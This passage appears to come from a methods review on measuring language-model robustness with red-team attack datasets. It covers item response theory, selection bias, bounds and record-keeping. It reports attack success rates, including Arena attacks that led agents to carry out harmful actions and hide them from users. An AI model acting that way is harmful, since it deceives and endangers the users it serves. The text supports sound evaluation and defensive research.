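θₘ is the model's robustness and bⱼ is the attack's strength. The model resists half the time when the two are equal. The discrimination aⱼ determines how sharply the chance of resistance rises with robustness. Because the formula accounts for each attack's strength, it puts models that faced different attacks on a common scale. It could therefore correct the example in which A faced only novices' attacks, provided enough attacks ran on several models.

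Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted this model to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. A single scale of safety did not describe the results well, since one factor explained 47% of the variation between models and three explained 77%. One of the three was general strictness about refusing. Models that scored well on HarmBench for refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on a test of answering harmless ones.

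*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) included 1,000 dialogues from Anthropic's early red-team dataset, which was not filtered for successful attacks. Of 77 models, 67 responded safely more than 95% of the time, yet their estimated robustness ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Exact positions at the top of the ranking depend on very little evidence, because a model with a score of 0.999 failed only one dialogue in 1,000.

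For red-team datasets, the main weakness is the assumption that one number describes a model's robustness. The formula accounts for how strong each attack is, which would be enough if the assumption held, because filtering on A would then just leave unusually strong attacks. But A and B in the two-model example have different weaknesses, and the formula has no term for attacks that suit a particular model. Fitting it to new runs of the attacks kept for A would wrongly make A appear much less robust than B.

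A model with crossed random effects can include such a term. One version is

log odds of success = μ + αₘ + βⱼ + δ × ownⱼₘ + γⱼₘ,

where αₘ is the target model's vulnerability, βⱼ is the attack's strength, and γⱼₘ is how well the attack suits that target. The variable ownⱼₘ is 1 if the attack was kept for that model and 0 otherwise, so δ measures the average advantage of own attacks. In a pool of attacks kept for A and for B, δ would absorb the 13-fold difference in odds, and A, B and N would come out equally vulnerable. This uses all the data, whereas leaving out own attacks discards some. It assumes, though, that the advantage is the same for every model. In the Arena, it seems to have been far larger for Opus than for most others.

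*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a similar statistical model to 29,923 results from 54 models on ordinary agent tasks. It includes a term for models that do unusually well or badly on a particular benchmark, which can change a ranking even when the average differences between models stay the same. For a pooled corpus, the equivalent would be a term for each pair of model and source dataset.

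These methods also need many models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and picked the 25 AdvBench requests that discriminated most between models in the first half. In the second half, those requests kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. Adding prior assumptions about plausible values raised this to 68%. The Arena benchmark has results for only 15 models, so its estimates would probably be even less stable.

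A good fit also does not restore the 6% level. Both teams discarded items that gave every model the same or nearly the same result, because such items cannot separate models. In an unfiltered dataset, most of those items would be attacks that always fail. To turn θ back into a success rate, an evaluator has to know how strong attacks are in the population of interest, and a filtered dataset lacks that information.

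The two papers also use their estimates to pick short tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed only about ten well-chosen items to approximate the full score on some benchmarks. But a short test is also a selected sample. It favours items that a given model resists about half the time, so the raw success rate can't be interpreted without the fitted formula.

A filter that keeps the attacks with the highest success rates could easily select ones that are worse at distinguishing safe models from unsafe ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two hypothetical attack procedures that each beat unsafe models 90% of the time. One beats safe models 10% of the time, so a failed attack divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. The other beats safe models 85% of the time, so it succeeds more often overall, but a failed attack divides those odds by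 only 1.5.

### Standardization and transportability

Standardization replaces the accidental mix of attacks in a pool with a stated one. The evaluator divides the attacks into types, measures the target model's success rate rₖ on each type k, and averages the rates using the share πₖ of each type in the population of interest:

standardized rate = Σₖ πₖ rₖ.

In this invented example, a developer tests a model with and without a screening classifier.

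| Attack type | Share of pool | Share of real attacks | ASR without classifier | ASR with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 80% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Translated | 20% | 90% | 5% | 4% |

In the pool, the ASR is 25% without the classifier and 8.8% with it. With the real shares, the figures are 7.5% and 4.6%, so the classifier's benefit shrinks from 16.2 percentage points to 2.9.

The goal distribution in the threat model of Chouldechova and colleagues is the natural place to state the shares, but the shares still need a source and may be inaccurate. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that what users type depends on the interface, their workflow and the model's earlier responses. Attackers also change their methods when a defence works, so shares from last month's logs may already be wrong.

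The benefit of the classifier is a causal effect, and Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl developed a theory of when such effects carry over from one population to another, which they call transportability. An analyst draws a diagram of the causes of the outcome and marks each place where the two populations may differ. If they differ only in the mix of some measured characteristic z, the effect of an action x in the new population follows from

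P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z).

The asterisk marks the new population, and do(x) means someone sets x, for example by switching the classifier on. The calculation is the same as in the table, but the theory adds a test of whether it is justified. It is not justified if the populations also differ in some unmeasured cause of the outcome.

A success filter creates such a difference. Role-play attacks in a filtered pool are stronger than role-play attacks in general, so the 30% in the table is too high for real role-play attacks, and the estimate of the classifier's benefit may be wrong too. Dividing the attacks into finer types helps only if those types separate stronger attacks from weaker ones.

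*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) applies Bareinboim and Pearl's diagrams to judges. It converts a cheap judge's scores into estimates of a more expensive reference judgement, then tests whether the conversion still holds for a different system or setting. Red-team evaluators could use this kind of test before applying one judge correction to several target models. Wan and colleagues' results suggest that the correction would sometimes fail the test, since the HarmBench classifier missed far more of the real successes on Llama 3 than on Llama 2. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) notes that transportability gives stronger results than other approaches, but for a narrower class of conclusions. It is better suited to assessing whether a defence helps than to assessing how safe a model is.

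### Bounds when the selection is unknown

When nobody knows how the compilers chose the attacks, or when the failures are missing from the data, an evaluator can still calculate the lowest and highest rates that fit the data. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes the basic method, which the economist Charles Manski proposed in 1989. For a success rate, the lower bound counts every missing outcome as a failure and the upper bound counts every one as a success, so the difference between them equals the share of outcomes that are missing. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that, without further information, no valid range can be narrower.

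The Arena data are a real example, because nobody judged about three-quarters of the attempts. Counting all of those as failures gives a success rate of 3.2%, and counting them all as successes gives 78%. The upper bound is not credible, because participants had read the responses and had every reason to submit successes. Under the mild assumption that unjudged attempts succeeded no more often than submitted ones, the upper bound falls to 12.8%.

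Bounds also show how useful each piece of information is. In the two-model example, model B's true rate is 6%, and the range of possible rates narrows as the compilers of the dataset filtered on model A disclose more.

| What the evaluator has | Possible range for B's rate |
|---|---|
| The 60 kept attacks and their results on B | 0% to 100% |
| Also the number of attacks tried, 1,000 | 0.8% to 94.8% |
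| Also each kept attack's success probability on A | 2% to 92% |
| Also results on B for a random tenth of the failures | About 2% to 10% |

The last range is a 95% confidence interval, and the others don't account for chance. Estimating each attack's success probability takes many reruns and barely narrows the range, while a small sample of failures narrows it far more. Without that sample, an evaluator could assume that attacks that failed on A succeed on B no more often than those that worked on A, which would give a range of 0.8% to 13.3%. This assumption is reasonable for most pairs of models, but it can be wrong if B has a weakness that A lacks.

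### What a dataset should record

None of these calculations creates new evidence. Kaur uses the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, to show that relabelling or aggregating finished results cannot increase the evidence they contain. The biases a later evaluator can correct therefore depend mostly on what the compilers wrote down.

| Entry in the record | What it makes possible |
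|---|---|
| Every attempt with its outcome, or at least the numbers of attempts and successes for each model | The source model's unfiltered rate, and bounds for other models |
| A random sample of failed attacks, with the share sampled | The unfiltered rate on any target model |
| Source model, version, system prompt, settings and date | Reruns, and leaving out own attacks |
| Selection rule, including the number of tries allowed | Inverse-probability weighting |
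| Rerun rate and number of runs per attack | Removing the winner's curse |
| Judge, its instructions and its cutoff | Rescoring by a common standard |
| Release rule, with the number and average strength of withheld attacks | Combining public and private attacks |
| Parent dataset and family of near-copies | Honest confidence intervals and clean splits |

A dataset needs to define what counts as an attempt. Dziemian and colleagues counted attempts, submissions and successes separately, so others can calculate bounds for the Arena.

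The entry for the judge should include each part of the verdict. In most Arena scenarios, an attack had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and hide it from the user. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10 on each criterion, where every score had to be above 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the remaining checks, which gives its 8.5% ASR. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 24% of the harmful actions passed the remaining checks. The relative gap between the two models is therefore smaller if harmful actions count whether or not the user notices.

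The way compilers select prompts can affect how much the choice of judge matters. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that scoring methods disagreed most about responses to HarmEval prompts, which the compilers had selected for highly toxic wording using a classifier. The standard deviation between scoring methods was 19.7 percentage points for HarmEval and 10.7 for StrongREJECT, whose prompts ask for specific, checkable information. A dataset's record should therefore describe filters on wording as well as filters on success.

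A model's name is not enough to identify it, because providers sometimes change the model behind a name without notice. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected new responses to 500 chosen items from 16 online services, compared them with earlier ones, and correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models. An evaluator who reruns an old dataset could compare new responses with the stored ones in the same way to check whether the name still refers to the model the compilers attacked.

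Medical reviewers have two tools for related problems. PRISMA-IPD is a checklist for reporting meta-analyses of individual participant data. It covers how reviewers requested, obtained and checked the data, and which eligible studies provided none. ROB-ME is a tool for judging the risk of bias from missing evidence, including whether results are absent from a meta-analysis because of their p-value, size or direction. Someone who pools red-team datasets could adopt most of both by listing the datasets they could not obtain and the likely reasons.

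Neither PRISMA-IPD nor ROB-ME covers the success filter, because trials do not normally enrol only patients for whom the treatment has already worked. The selection rule, the number of tries and the rerun rate have no real counterpart in either instrument. Reviewers apply both instruments when they combine studies, often years after the trials ended, and can still ask the original researchers for data. Compilers of red-team datasets have to keep the record from the start, because the source model may no longer be available later.

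### Costs and misuse

Most entries take almost no work to record, since any team that runs a contest already has the counts, dates and rules. Testing a sample of failures on other models takes more compute. Dziemian and colleagues considered it impractical to test every contest attempt on every model, which would have taken about four million runs. Testing the 2,679 successful attacks took about 39,000 runs, and a random sample of 2,000 failures would have added 30,000 more. If 1% of those failures succeeded on a given model, the margin of error for that rate would be about 0.4 percentage points.

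Full logs also help researchers find problems. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) groups those found by reading the logs of agent tests, including faults in the test itself, results that would not hold in real use, and dangerous actions by agents that scored well. Outsiders can also use logs to answer questions that the original team left open. The organisers of one attack contest discussed transfer between models without giving a rate, and *CounterSteer* calculated one from the submissions they released. Pan and Pan, by contrast, published totals but not the models' responses, so nobody else can try a better adjustment than the number of editable steps.

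The main objection to fuller logs is the risk of misuse, which applies to failed attacks as well as successful ones. In the two-model example, 940 attacks fail on A, and about 52 of them would work on B in a single attempt. A team that withholds its successful attacks but publishes its failed ones could therefore be releasing attacks that work on other models.

Most of the corrections do not require the text of the attacks. A team could publish a table that lists each attack's anonymous number, family of near-copies, the models it ran on, the dates and the outcomes. Outsiders could use it to calculate unfiltered rates, leave out each model's own attacks and fit models of attack strength. They could not run the attacks on a new model or check the judge's decisions, so someone with access to the text would have to do both. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and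 Innovation already hold the complete Arena data. Either could run a random sample of the failed attacks on each new model and publish the rates without releasing the prompts.
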